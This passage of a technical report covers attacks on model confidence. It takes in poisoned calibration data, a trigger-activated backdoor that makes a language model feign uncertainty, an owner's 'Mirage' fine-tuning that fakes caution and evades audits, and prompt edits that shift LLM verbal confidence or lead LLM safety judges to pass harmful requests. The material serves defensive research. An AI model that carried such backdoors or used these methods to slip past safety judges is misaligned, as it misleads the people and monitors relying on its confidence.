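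Changing one label raised the rate at which the sets missed the true class from 10.3% to 12.8%, and changing two raised it to 14.1%. Zargarbashi and colleagues' defence requires the designer to guess how many labels an attacker could have changed, then calculates the lowest threshold that the original labels could have produced. It restored coverage to 90%, but the average set on clean data grew from 1.41 classes to 1.58 when the defence assumed one changed label.

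A short calculation suggests that temperature scaling is also sensitive to bad labels. The fitting procedure chooses the temperature $T$ that minimises the usual loss on the held-out data. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

$$\sum_i z_{i,y_i} = \sum_i\sum_k p_k(x_i;T)\,z_{i,k}$$

where $z_{i,k}$ is the logit of class $k$ for image $i$, $y_i$ is the image's label and $p_k$ is the softmax output after division by $T$. Suppose the classifier's chosen sign has the same lead over all the other signs, which are tied, on each of 1,000 held-out images. The equation then makes the confidence equal to the share of answers that match the labels. If 970 match, the confidence is 0.97 and the vehicle acts.

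An attacker who mislabels 30 of the correctly classified images lowers the fitted confidence to 0.94, and the vehicle slows down at every sign. If the attacker instead relabels the 30 misread images with the classifier's wrong answers, all 1,000 labels match its predictions and the fitted confidence moves towards 1. In both cases, the ECE would be close to zero if the engineers computed it on the same 1,000 images. In a real classifier, the leads differ between images, and a label on an image with a large lead has more influence on $T$, so fewer than 30 changes might be enough to lower the confidence.

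Scholten and Günnemann's results suggest that poisoned training data are harder to defend against than poisoned calibration data. Their defence splits the data into separate parts, so that one bad example can affect only one, and then takes votes. On CIFAR-10, they could guarantee that more than 93% of prediction sets would not lose a class when 4 of 1,000 calibration images were poisoned. With 4 poisoned training images, they could guarantee this for just over 34%, because training data affect both the calibration threshold and the scores of new inputs. Protecting against poisoned training data also raised the average set size to 3.18 classes, so a vehicle that acted only on single-class sets would often slow down.

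### A backdoor that makes a language model unsure

Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty is Fragile*, built backdoors that change a language model's uncertainty, but not its answer, when a trigger appears in the question. The attacker fine-tunes the weights of a clean model and doesn't need to know how the developer trained it. In the experiments, the fine-tuning data were 2,000 multiple-choice questions, half of them with a trigger. The trigger was a short inserted string, a small change to the wording of the prompt, or a rewrite of the prompt in Shakespearean style.

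Before fine-tuning, the attacker records the model's own answer $a$ to each question. For a question with the trigger, the training loss is

$$\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(U\,\|\,p\bigr) - \log p_a$$

where $p$ is the model's list of probabilities for the options, $U$ gives every option the same probability, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. The first term flattens the probabilities and the second keeps the original answer on top. Questions without the trigger use only the second term. With six options, the ideal result for the attacker is a confidence just above one in six.

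Zeng and colleagues tested four models with 7 to 34 billion parameters on a question set that they had not used for fine-tuning. With the inserted string, the attack succeeded on 100% of the questions for three models and 97.2% for the fourth, and accuracy on clean questions stayed close to its original level. However, they counted any increase in uncertainty as a success, however small, so the success rate does not measure how often confidence would fall below a fixed threshold. The experiments covered only multiple-choice questions and attacks that increase uncertainty.

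The backdoor partly carried over to new material. On four-option medical exam questions, its success rate was 57.2% for Mistral-7B and much higher for the other three models. The backdoor was also hard to remove. Fine-tuning Mistral-7B further on 2,000 clean questions left the success rate at 100%, and a filter that deletes suspicious words from the prompt reduced it only to 98%. Setting the smallest 20% of the weights to zero worked best, but the rate was still 76.8%.

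Confidence can also change after training and testing. Machine unlearning removes the influence of particular training data from a finished model, for example after a deletion request. *Towards Unveiling Predictive Uncertainty Vulnerabilities in the Context of the Right to Be Forgotten* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studied attacks on this process. The attacks manipulated uncertainty more effectively than attacks designed to cause wrong labels, and existing defences did not stop them. A calibration report made before the deletion would not describe the resulting model.

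### Mirage: an owner who fakes caution

The model's owner has the most access of all. The dishonest lender described earlier, who labels unwanted applicants "uncertain", can use a training method that Rabanser and colleagues call Mirage. The owner first trains an ordinary model and calibrates it with temperature scaling. The owner then chooses a region of inputs and fine-tunes the model with two different losses. Outside the region, the loss is the usual one. Inside, the loss pulls the model's outputs towards

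$$t(k) = \begin{cases}\varepsilon + \dfrac{1-\varepsilon}{K} & \text{for the true class}\\[2mm] \dfrac{1-\varepsilon}{K} & \text{for every other class}\end{cases}$$

Here ε is the extra probability that the true class receives, not a perturbation budget. With 20 classes and an ε of 0.15, the true class gets about 0.19 and each of the others about 0.04. The model still gives the right answer, but its confidence is so low that almost any threshold would reject it.

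Rabanser and colleagues tested Mirage on five datasets. One consisted of artificial points from three overlapping groups. The others were CIFAR-100 photographs sorted into 20 broad classes, faces sorted by age (UTKFace), loan records (Credit) and census records used to predict income (Adult). The last column of the table gives the gap between confidence and accuracy in the bin where Mirage places the targeted inputs.

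| Dataset | Targeted region | Share of data | Accuracy before and after | ECE before and after | Gap in targeted bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | A rectangle within one group | 5.31% | 97.62%, 97.58% | 0.033, 0.091 | 0.372 |
| CIFAR-100 | Willow trees | 1.00% | 83.98%, 83.92% | 0.066, 0.182 | 0.585 |
| UTKFace | White men | 22.92% | 56.91%, 56.98% | 0.067, 0.173 | 0.329 |
| Credit | Under 35, low credit score, home improvement loan | 2.16% | 91.71%, 91.78% | 0.009, 0.029 | 0.114 |
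| Adult | Married, in a professional job | 8.39% | 85.02%, 84.93% | 0.011, 0.023 | 0.092 |

Accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on every dataset, so an accuracy test would not detect Mirage. The ECE rose on all five datasets, but a similar attack may be possible with a smaller rise, which would make it harder to detect. Willow trees are 1% of the CIFAR-100 images, and changing the confidence of 1% of the answers can change the ECE by at most 0.02. The measured rise was 0.116, so the fine-tuning probably also changed the model's confidence on many other images.

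An owner could avoid that side effect by adding neurons to the network. Rabanser and colleagues proved that such neurons can change the outputs by a chosen amount inside a region and leave them exactly the same outside it. The region must be a range of values for some of the input features, such as an age below 35 and a credit score below 600, so the method suits loan records much better than photographs. The added neurons can also raise confidence by increasing the logit of the class the owner favours.

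The owner can also make the attack milder. With ε at 0.8, Mirage's target confidence on the willow images is 0.81, and the ECE rose from 0.066 before the attack to 0.068. Rabanser and colleagues consider this setting less useful to an attacker because the targeted inputs are harder to separate from ordinary ones. But a system with a threshold of 0.95, like the vehicle, would still reject most inputs with a confidence near 0.81, so the owner needs to distort the confidence less when the threshold is higher.

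### Confidential Guardian: an audit without access to the weights

Rabanser and colleagues also designed a three-step audit, Confidential Guardian, for owners who want to keep their model secret. It uses zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique for proving a statement without revealing the information behind it.

1. The owner commits to a model cryptographically and can't swap it for another afterwards. The auditor supplies a reference dataset with known labels.
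2. The owner runs the model on the reference data and proves that the reported confidences really came from it.
3. The owner proves whether the gap between confidence and accuracy is within a public tolerance in every confidence bin. The auditor learns only whether the model passed.

Checking every bin matters because the overall ECE can hide the attack. Rabanser and colleagues suggest a tolerance of 0.01 to 0.03 for the ECE. At 0.03, the attacked Credit and Adult models would pass a check of overall ECE, though both have a bin with a gap of at least 0.09. The other three models would fail even before the attack. Because honest models can also have poor calibration, Rabanser and colleagues treat a failed audit as a reason to investigate.

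Each bin also needs enough images. In a bin with 100 images and a true accuracy of 50%, the measured accuracy typically differs from the true value by about 0.05 by chance, so even a perfectly calibrated model would often exceed a tolerance of 0.03. Reducing this chance error to 0.01 takes 2,500 images.

Large reference sets are practical for small models but not for image classifiers. The proof takes 0.42 seconds per record for the Credit model, or about an hour for its 9,000 reference records. For the face classifier, a ResNet-50, Rabanser and colleagues estimate 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes of communication per image. Its 4,741 reference images would take about 18 days on the single laptop they used for the benchmarks, although an auditor could spread the work over many machines.

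The audit works only if the reference data cover the affected region. As Rabanser and colleagues removed more of the targeted inputs from the reference data, Mirage became much harder to detect. With none left, the models were still slightly underconfident, probably because the fine-tuning had also affected similar inputs. An auditor who suspects discrimination can collect extra records from the groups concerned. With a backdoor, the affected inputs are those that contain the trigger, and an auditor who doesn't know the trigger has no practical way to include them in the reference data.

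### What an assessor needs to know about a model's origin

A calibration report describes one set of weights on one dataset. An assessor first needs evidence that the vehicle runs the same weights and temperature as the tested system, such as a cryptographic fingerprint of both taken during the test. Any later fine-tuning, unlearning or recalibration requires a new report.

The assessor also needs the history of those weights, including who trained the original model, who fine-tuned it and who could contribute training data. A supplier that started from a downloaded model may unknowingly deliver a backdoor that its own tests on clean data would not reveal. If the data was collected from the internet, it may be impossible to name all the contributors. The assessor should then assume that an outsider could have poisoned a small share of it. Li and colleagues' attack had a large effect with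 as little as 2% of the data poisoned.

Calibration labels are easier to check because there are fewer of them. If an attacker has changed 30 of 1,000 labels, an independent person who relabels 100 images at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the changes. If there are only 100 or 150 images, relabelling all of them takes little work. The engineers should also measure the ECE on different images from those they used to fit the temperature, with labels from a different source.

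Finally, the assessor needs to know who chose the reference data and when the owner first saw them. An owner who sees the images before committing to a model can train it to look well calibrated on them. Even reference data that the owner has not seen can't rule out an unknown trigger. If the assessor cannot establish who controlled the weights and the training data, the report may support a value of P for ordinary signs, but not for signs that an attacker has prepared the model to misread.

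## Experiments on language models that state their confidence in words

A language model can also serve as a classifier. For example, a website might ask one whether a message is harmful, act on the answer if the model's confidence is at least 95%, and otherwise send the message to a human reviewer. But the model often writes its confidence as a number, such as "harmless, 90%", after reading text that the attacker partly wrote.

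### Written numbers and token probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and computes a softmax probability for every possible next token. If the answer is a single letter, the probabilities of A, B, C and D give a confidence much like an image classifier's. Verbal confidence is a number that the model writes in its response. The model may write "95%" after "B" even if the probability of "B" was 0.6, because it generates "95%" as a likely continuation of the text and doesn't calculate it from that probability.

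A model's verbal confidence and its answer's token probabilities contain different information. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that a model's internal state just after its answer explained 38% of the variance in verbal confidence beyond what the token probabilities explained.

Developers use verbal confidence largely because many commercial models do not reveal token probabilities. It is also useful to a black-box attacker, who can read the number in every reply. The preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' confidence exceeds their accuracy on average, even without an attacker.

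### Small edits that lower confidence

The most detailed attack study is *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2025). The study mainly tested Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, with a smaller trial on Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o, all of which date from 2024 or earlier. It used 200 questions from each of three datasets, which cover medical entrance exams (MedMCQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and true-or-false questions that need several steps of reasoning (StrategyQA).

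The researchers asked the model for its confidence in four ways. In the first, the model gave an answer and a percentage directly. In the second, it reasoned step by step before giving both. In the third, it gave a percentage for each step, and the researchers combined them. In the fourth, it reasoned three times with some randomness, and the researchers averaged the percentages and took the most common answer.

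The perturbation attacks search for small edits to the text that lower the stated confidence. Some replace the most influential words with synonyms or misspellings, while others make random typos or word changes. A model that compares sentences must rate the edited text at least 80% similar to the original. The table shows the results for random word changes. The rows for instructions and worked examples cover only the two most robust ways of asking, direct and step by step.

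| Model | Text the attacker edits | Average fall in confidence (points) | Questions with a fall | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 | The question | 7.6 | 42.5% | 42.0% | 74.0% |
| Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 | The developer's instructions | 11.2 | 43.0% | 46.0% | 68.3% |
| Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 | A worked example in the prompt | 9.0 | 43.3% | 54.6% | 80.2% |
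| Llama-3-70B | The question | 4.7 | 32.5% | 26.6% | 61.5% |
| GPT-4o | The question | 6.6 | 46.7% | 25.0% | 58.4% |

The average falls are small because confidence did not fall on more than half of the questions. Where it did fall in the first row, it fell by 17.6 points on average. The largest such average was about 30 points, when the attack added random typos and GPT-3.5 gave a percentage for each step. GPT-3.5 stated 95% confidence more often than any other value, so even a five-point fall would send many of its answers to the website's reviewer.

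The attacks stopped as soon as the answer changed, so the table's results include cases where the model gave a different answer as well as cases where only its confidence fell. Obadinma and Zhu also ran a version that had to keep the answer the same, which makes it a calibration attack. It lowered confidence by an average of 7.1 points, compared with 7.6 for the original version, so verbal confidence is vulnerable even when the answer doesn't change.

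### One phrase for every question

Obadinma and Zhu also adapted methods from jailbreaking, which means writing prompts that bypass a model's safety training. An evolutionary search finds a single phrase that lowers confidence on many questions, and the attacker adds it to the developer's instructions. With their settings, the main search takes 36,000 to 65,000 calls to the model, but the attacker can reuse the phrase indefinitely.

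A phrase of 20 unrelated words lowered average confidence by 10.3 points on Llama-3-8B and 1.6 points on GPT-3.5. More natural sentences lowered it by 3.4 points on Llama-3-8B and 6.7 points on GPT-3.5. The results varied widely, and the largest fall was 29.5 points, when Llama-3-8B reasoned step by step.

As a control, the researchers added 20 randomly chosen words about confidence. On Llama-3-8B, this changed 45.2% of the right answers and 62.0% of the wrong ones, while average confidence fell by only 0.3 points. Many of the answer changes under attack may therefore come from the model's sensitivity to added text rather than from the attack's search for effective words. Such changes are harder to catch with a confidence threshold, because the stated confidence barely moves.

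Attacks that target only the answer show the same weakness. On film reviews that other researchers had altered to cause misclassification, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 100% to 86.3% when it answered directly, but its average confidence fell only from 92.7% to 90.4%. Obadinma and Zhu also deleted words from questions in order of importance, and average confidence stayed within 15 points of its original level even when most of a question was gone.

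### Raising confidence by asking for it

An attacker who wants a wrong answer to pass the threshold needs high confidence instead. Obadinma and Zhu did not design attacks that raise confidence, and argue that the models are already so confident that there is less room to raise it. But one of their side experiments shows that raising it can be easy.

In one experiment, the question included a sentence in which the user claimed to be 100% confident. GPT-3.5's average confidence rose from 94.6% to 100.0% when it answered directly, and from 69.1% to 97.4% when it gave a percentage for each step. At those levels, a confidence threshold rejects almost no answers. Asking for a low confidence score reduced the average for direct answers to 32.0%.

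The same claim in the developer's instructions had much less effect, raising the average for the step-by-step percentages by only 1.2 points. This makes the website easier to attack, because an outsider can usually write the message but not the instructions.

### Defences that failed or made things worse

Obadinma and Zhu tested four defences on Llama-3-8B against the more natural phrases, including one that used another language model to paraphrase the prompt. On the medical questions with direct answers, confidence on the paraphrased attack prompts was 34.5 points below its original level. Without the defence, these phrases lowered average confidence in direct answers by at most 13.6 points on any of the three datasets.

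The defence SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each and combines the answers. It changed the stated confidence on 71.5% to 100% of unattacked prompts. The other two defences were filters, one for improbable text and one for gibberish. In eight of nine tests, each filter missed more than half of the attacked questions on which stated confidence had fallen.

The attacks also worked about as well when the models chose their confidence from a scale of phrases such as "very certain", or when they rated their confidence in the answer in a separate step.

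Training may be more promising. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) trained guard models, language models that filter harmful text, to classify a text consistently when it is reworded without changing its meaning. Their calibration also improved, although the training did not aim for that. Stability under ordinary paraphrases is a weaker property than resistance to an attacker who searches for the most damaging one.

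### Persuasion and rewording

An attacker can also argue with the model. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) exposed models to several rounds of persuasion, using four kinds of appeal. Asking a model to state its confidence from 0 to 5 made it easier to persuade in 12 of 18 combinations of model and dataset. GPT-4o-mini consistently became easier to persuade, while Llama 3.2-3B and Mistral 7B became harder to persuade on some datasets.

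When a model changed its answer, its confidence had usually been falling over several rounds, and low starting confidence predicted the change. A system that tracks confidence through a conversation might therefore detect persuasion early, but it would have no trend to track if the attacker sent only one message.

Ordinary rewording does far less damage than an attack. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports average robustness scores for verbal confidence of 0.986 when the request for an answer was reworded and 0.913 when the request for a confidence was reworded. A supplier who tests only with ordinary rewordings could conclude that verbal confidence is stable and miss the larger changes an attacker can find by searching.

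### Judges and safety filters under attack

Developers often use language models as judges to grade other models' outputs or decide whether a request is safe. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) tested guard models on jailbreak attacks and found that their ECE was generally higher when classifying users' prompts than when classifying the replies. This may be because the attacker writes the prompt directly but influences the reply only through another model. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cites evidence that judges' calibration worsens under jailbreak attacks, and warns that an attacker can keep generating candidates until a judge makes a mistake.

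An automated judge's average confidence may not show where it is unreliable. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) used such a judge on replies from 12 models and rechecked 10% of its verdicts. Across the models, the judge's average confidence correlated only weakly with its agreement with the recheck (0.31, not statistically significant). Agreement was lowest for the models that jailbreaks succeeded against most often, where the judge's errors mattered most. Each model's agreement figure is based on only about 80 replies.

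*Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on current models. It compares GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and three GLM models with two guard models and Jev, a commercial judge that writes no text and returns a probability for each possible answer. The GPT and GLM judges wrote their probabilities as text. Every judge received the same attacks, and most tests used 100 cases.

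The most effective attack on the moderation of harmful requests added a sentence asking only for a general explanation of why someone might do such a thing. It led GPT-6 Astra to let through 56% of the requests it had previously flagged, compared with 9% for Jev. Jev did not keep this advantage on phishing emails. Forged notes from earlier security checks led Jev to let through 29% of the emails it had flagged, compared with 33% for GPT-6 Astra and 8% to 11% for the GLM judges.

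Li and colleagues checked whether Jev's wrong verdicts stayed confident under the moderation attack, but did not check this for other models or attacks. The attack weakened the verdict on 19 of the 79 requests Jev had flagged, and 7 of those 19 passed completely. Jev's confidence was below 0.7 on all seven, so a threshold of 0.7 would have sent them to a reviewer.

This is a good result for the threshold, but with only seven cases, the true rate of confident escapes could be as high as 35%. The attack was also meant to make the request look less harmful, not to keep Jev's confidence high. Image attacks that stop as soon as the label changes gave similarly reassuring results until researchers began to maximise confidence.

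Another attack in the same study targeted availability. A sentence saying that the wording might sound alarming but was legitimate raised the share of harmless requests that the GLM judges did not pass from 9–12% to 19–31%.

### Do token probabilities or repeated sampling hold up better?

Obadinma and Zhu compared verbal confidence with confidence from token probabilities on Llama-3-8B with direct answers. On StrategyQA, random word changes lowered average verbal confidence from 43.4% to 22.3%, while token-probability confidence rose slightly, from 92.3% to 92.8%. But the attack targeted only verbal confidence, and it changed 36.2% of the correct answers. Because token probabilities stayed above 90% on average while answers changed, they don't protect against confident errors. An attacker can also target them directly, as with the backdoor that flattens a language model's answer probabilities.

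Token probabilities seem better calibrated than verbal confidence. *ProbGuard* (2026) estimates the risk of a harmful reply from the model's output probabilities, and these estimates had a lower ECE and Brier score than verbal confidence on nearly all datasets. It also detected jailbreak attempts early. A jailbreak is meant to obtain a harmful reply, but an attacker who knew about ProbGuard would also try to lower the estimated risk.

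Averaging verbal confidence over three samples did not protect it. Under random word changes, the average fell further than the confidence of a single step-by-step answer in all six combinations of the two main models and three datasets. Chance may explain part of this, because the search can keep an edit that happened to coincide with three low confidence scores.

Comparing the answers themselves can fail in a different way, because a model that has learned a common misconception repeats it in every sample. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) sampled five answers to each TruthfulQA question, grouped those with the same meaning and measured how much the groups varied. Even without an attack, this separated right from wrong answers only slightly better than guessing, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.58.

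### What carries over from image classifiers

With both classifiers and language models, an attacker can distort confidence without changing the answer, needs only black-box access, and can produce high confidence on input with little meaning. An attack can also improve the expected calibration error (ECE). In one test on Llama-3-70B, an attack that lowered confidence reduced the ECE from 0.300 to 0.187 because the model had been overconfident.

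The ceiling of $1 - q/K$ on the ECE does not apply to verbal confidence. It depends on the largest of $K$ softmax outputs being at least $1/K$, but a language model can write any number. On the true-or-false questions, Llama-3-8B's average verbal confidence in its direct answers was below 50% even before any attack. In principle, an attacker could make a model state 0% confidence in its right answers and 100% in its wrong ones, which would give an ECE of 1.

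Testing is also noisier than with a typical image classifier, which gives the same output each time it receives the same image. When Li and colleagues resent unaltered moderation requests, the GPT and GLM judges changed their decision 4.8% to 8.6% of the time, compared with 1% for Jev. An attack that appears to succeed on 5% of requests may therefore have had no effect.

The biggest difference from image attacks is the perturbation budget. A change of 8/255 per pixel almost never turns a stop sign into another sign, but deleting "pregnant" from a medical question can change the right answer while leaving the text more than 80% similar. Some of the changed answers in Obadinma and Zhu's experiments may therefore be correct answers to the altered question. Li and colleagues make a similar point about their strongest moderation attack, where the altered message is only a question about why someone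 might do something harmful, so a judge that passes it is not necessarily wrong.

A similarity score is also a poor measure of an attacker's strength. When Obadinma and Zhu lowered the required similarity from 80% to 40% on the medical questions, the average fall in confidence grew by 8.6 points for typos on Llama-3-8B, but by no more than 0.5 points for any attack on GPT-3.5. An analyst can set clearer limits for a language model by listing which parts of the prompt an outsider can write and testing with any text an attacker might put there.

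## Comparisons of adversarially trained and standard models

Adversarial training is the usual defence against attacks that change a classifier's answer. In Obadinma and colleagues' experiments, it also limited the damage to confidence, lowering the ECE on attacked traffic signs from 0.419 to 0.160. Whether a vehicle would benefit from an adversarially trained sign classifier depends on how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy on ordinary signs, and on how far an attacker can still shift that confidence.

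### The min-max objective

Standard training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the loss small after an attacker has altered each image as harmfully as the perturbation budget allows:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathcal L\bigl(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\bigr)\Bigr]$$

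The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is the training. The training program runs a few steps of PGD on each batch of images, then updates the weights on the altered images with their original labels. It computes a new attack for every batch because a change that caused misclassification under the old weights may not do so under the new ones. With ten PGD steps, this takes about eleven times as many gradient computations as standard training.

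### Why adversarial training lowers confidence

Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, derived the effect for two classes, A and B. Suppose that images of a certain kind belong to class A with probability $z$. Under standard training, the output that minimises the loss is $z$ itself, so the ideal classifier is perfectly calibrated. Now let an attacker lower the output of the true class by β, whichever class that is. If the network's output for class A is α before the attack, its average loss is

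$$-z\log(\alpha-\beta)-(1-z)\log(1-\alpha-\beta)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives

$$\alpha = z-\beta(2z-1)$$

When $z$ is above one half, α is smaller than $z$, so the best defence is for the network to be less confident than the evidence warrants. With $z = 0.97$ and β = 0.025, the output falls to 0.947, and a vehicle with a threshold of 0.95 slows down at a sign it would otherwise have acted on. The output falls because the logarithmic loss is very large when the correct class has a probability close to zero. If the network kept its output at 0.97, the attack would reduce the probability of class B to 0.005 in the 3% of cases where B is correct. Lowering the output to 0.947 raises that probability to 0.028, and the reduction in loss outweighs the small extra loss in the other 97% of cases.

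The derivation covers only two classes and assumes that training reaches an equilibrium. It also treats β as fixed, although real training changes how far an attacker can move the output. Ledda and colleagues present it as a guide for research rather than a finished theory.

A less formal argument also suggests that adversarially trained models are underconfident on ordinary images. One adversarially trained ResNet-50 classifies 87% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly but only 49% of strongly attacked ones. It was trained on attacked images, so its confidence has to match an accuracy much lower than 87%. It was also trained to respond little to small changes, so it can't be much more confident on an original image than on the attacked version.

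Ledda and colleagues tested 23 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models. On unaltered images, 14 of the 15 CIFAR-10 models and seven of the eight ImageNet models were underconfident overall.

### Conflicting results on ordinary images

Researchers disagree about whether lower confidence means better calibration. In *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022) compared each of 71 adversarially trained models from RobustBench with a standard model of the same architecture. The robust models were consistently less overconfident, even on unaltered images.

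Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues came close to the opposite conclusion in *Beyond Accuracy* (not the earlier satellite-image study with the same main title). They measured 326 ImageNet models, including eleven pairs that allow a direct comparison. In these pairs, calibration error tended to rise with adversarial training, while accuracy fell from 82% to 74%. Emde and colleagues found much larger increases in calibration error. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Common Corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) trained with small perturbation budgets and found that calibration error rose slightly on clean images but fell substantially on corrupted ones.

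| Comparison | Measure | Standard | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grabinski, CIFAR-10 | Reported as ECE | 0.674 | 0.189 |
| Hesse, eleven ImageNet pairs | ECE combined with a class-by-class error | 0.0056 | 0.0068 |
| Hesse, three ImageNet pairs | ECE | 0.272 | 0.088 |
| Emde, CIFAR-10 | ECE | 0.031 | 0.207 |
| Emde, ImageNet | ECE | 0.037 | 0.090 |
| Kireev, clean images | ECE | 0.029 | 0.039 |
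| Kireev, corrupted images | ECE | 0.166 | 0.108 |

The values 0.0056 and 0.0068 are so small because of how Hesse and colleagues measured the error. They multiplied the ECE by a second error, computed separately for each of the thousand ImageNet classes, and took the square root. The second error is tiny because a model gives most classes a probability near zero for any one image. For example, an ECE of 0.05 and a class-by-class error of 0.0006 would combine to about 0.0055. The difference between the two groups is weak evidence, because it is significant only at p < 0.2.

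### An ECE that accurate models can't have

The largest number in the table, 0.674, can't be the ordinary ECE of an overconfident model. If confidence is at least as high as accuracy in every bin, the ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy, so it can't exceed the error rate. Grabinski and colleagues' standard CIFAR-10 models had an average accuracy of about 92%, which limits their average ECE to about 0.08.

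Underconfident models can have a larger ECE, but to reach 0.67 at this accuracy, the models' average confidence in their right answers would have to be about 0.36 or less. Grabinski and colleagues report instead that the standard models were highly confident in both their right and wrong answers.

The paper defines calibration error with a formula that has an adjustable exponent, but doesn't state which exponent was used for the table. A large exponent gives more weight to the worst bins and would raise the calibration error. That might explain part of the discrepancy, but the formula alone isn't enough to confirm it.

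The robust models' figure of 0.189 is more believable, because the 15 CIFAR-10 models that Ledda and colleagues took from the same leaderboard were underconfident by 0.19 on average. If 0.189 is an ordinary ECE, and the standard models are overconfident with an ordinary ECE of at most 0.08, then the comparison reverses, and adversarial training worsened calibration on clean CIFAR-10 images.

Hesse and colleagues tried to explain the conflict by repeating the comparison with models like those Grabinski and colleagues had used. They compared a ResNet-18, a ResNet-50 and a wide ResNet-50 with adversarially trained versions of each, and found an average ECE of 0.272 for the standard models and 0.088 for the robust ones. They concluded that the earlier finding holds for these architectures but not for a broader collection of models.

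The repeat has a similar problem. Hesse and colleagues list accuracies of 70%, 76% and 78% for the standard versions of these three networks. Even if these models gave every answer a confidence of 1, their average ECE would be only 0.253. The standard models in the repeat must therefore have been less accurate than those listed, or at least one of them must have been strongly underconfident. If underconfidence is the explanation, the repeat doesn't confirm that adversarial training corrects overconfidence.

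The paper doesn't name the weights of the standard models in the repeat, and many sets of weights exist for the same architecture. The listed weights give the opposite result. With adversarial training, the combined calibration error rises from 0.0021 to 0.0037 for the ResNet-50 and from 0.0023 to 0.0027 for the wide ResNet-50. Grabinski and colleagues' ImageNet results also involve more than one standard ResNet-50, since they report an accuracy of 76.1% in one place and 80.4% in another.

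### Lower confidence can help or harm calibration

If adversarial training lowers confidence relative to accuracy, and does so more at larger perturbation budgets, that would explain most of the remaining disagreement. The effect on ECE would then depend on how overconfident the standard model was. A 10-point reduction improves the ECE of a model that is overconfident by 15 percentage points, but a 23-point reduction leaves a model that was overconfident by 3 points underconfident by 20.

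Emde and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model fits the second case, because it was almost certainly underconfident. Its ECE was 20.7% without an attack and fell to 11.9% when an attacker raised the confidence of every answer. Kireev and colleagues' models fit the first case on corrupted images, where standard models tend to be badly overconfident. On clean images, their models trained with small budgets lost little calibration. Obadinma and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-50 had a lower ECE than the standard version on clean CIFAR-100 images, so adversarial training doesn't always harm calibration on clean images.

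The direction of the calibration error also matters for what Grabinski and colleagues call overconfidence, the average confidence in wrong answers. A model can score well on this measure by assigning low confidence to every answer. A classifier that gives every answer a confidence of 0.2 and is right 90% of the time has an overconfidence of only 0.2 but an ECE of 0.7. Grabinski and colleagues acknowledge that robust models are not always better calibrated on clean data. They have firmer evidence that robust models assign lower confidence to their errors. For the vehicle, this means fewer misreadings above a fixed confidence threshold but more needless slowing down.

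Other differences between the groups of models make the comparison harder to interpret. Many of the robust models on the leaderboard used extra training data, while Grabinski and colleagues trained the standard ones without any. In Hesse and colleagues' study, training convolutional networks on a larger set of images reduced the combined calibration error from 0.0048 to 0.0026, a bigger change than the one associated with adversarial training. Across all 326 models, they found no significant correlation between adversarial robustness and calibration error.

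### Can a robust model still rank its answers?

Temperature scaling with a temperature below 1 can correct much of a model's underconfidence if it is uniform. The usefulness of a confidence threshold then depends on how well confidence separates correct predictions from incorrect ones. Grabinski and colleagues measured this separation for several CIFAR-10 models using the area under the ROC curve.

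| Network and training | Unaltered images | PGD | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard | 0.896 | 0.094 | 0.835 |
| ResNet-18, adversarial | 0.852 | 0.959 | 0.973 |
| ResNet-18, adversarial, modified pooling | 0.890 | 0.983 | 0.992 |
| Wide ResNet, standard | 0.933 | 0.278 | 0.908 |
| Wide ResNet, adversarial | 0.885 | 0.964 | 0.982 |
| Wide ResNet, adversarial, learned activation | 0.897 | 0.976 | 0.988 |

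On unaltered images, the adversarially trained networks ranked their answers somewhat worse than the standard ones. The drop was smaller for networks with either of two modifications. One changes how the network reduces the resolution of its internal images, and the other replaces the ReLU function with one whose shape the network learns. Each modification appears in only one or a few models, so the evidence for them is limited.

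The robust models also make more mistakes. In the eleven ImageNet pairs, the error rate rose from 18% for the standard models to 26% for the robust ones. Even if the robust models' confidence ranked answers equally well, the vehicle would have to reject more signs to keep the same selective risk.

Weather may add to the difficulty. Grabinski and colleagues found that, on artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 images, robust models were better on average at ranking their answers by confidence, but worse than standard models when the corruption changed the colours or contrast of the whole image. These corruptions included fog and changes in brightness, contrast and saturation. Road cameras are exposed to fog and changes in brightness far more often than to attacks.

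Under PGD, the standard ResNet-18's area of 0.094 means that its wrong answers almost always had higher confidence than its right ones, while the robust version's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. However, this form of PGD is much like the attack used to train the robust models, and it isn't designed to produce confident errors.

### The uncertainty span

Ledda and colleagues proposed a measure that covers attacks in both directions. For each image, they search within the perturbation budget for the highest and the lowest uncertainty an attacker can produce. The difference is the uncertainty span:

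$$\mathrm{span}(x)=\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}H\bigl(f(x+\delta)\bigr)-\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}H\bigl(f(x+\delta)\bigr),\qquad H(p)=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$$

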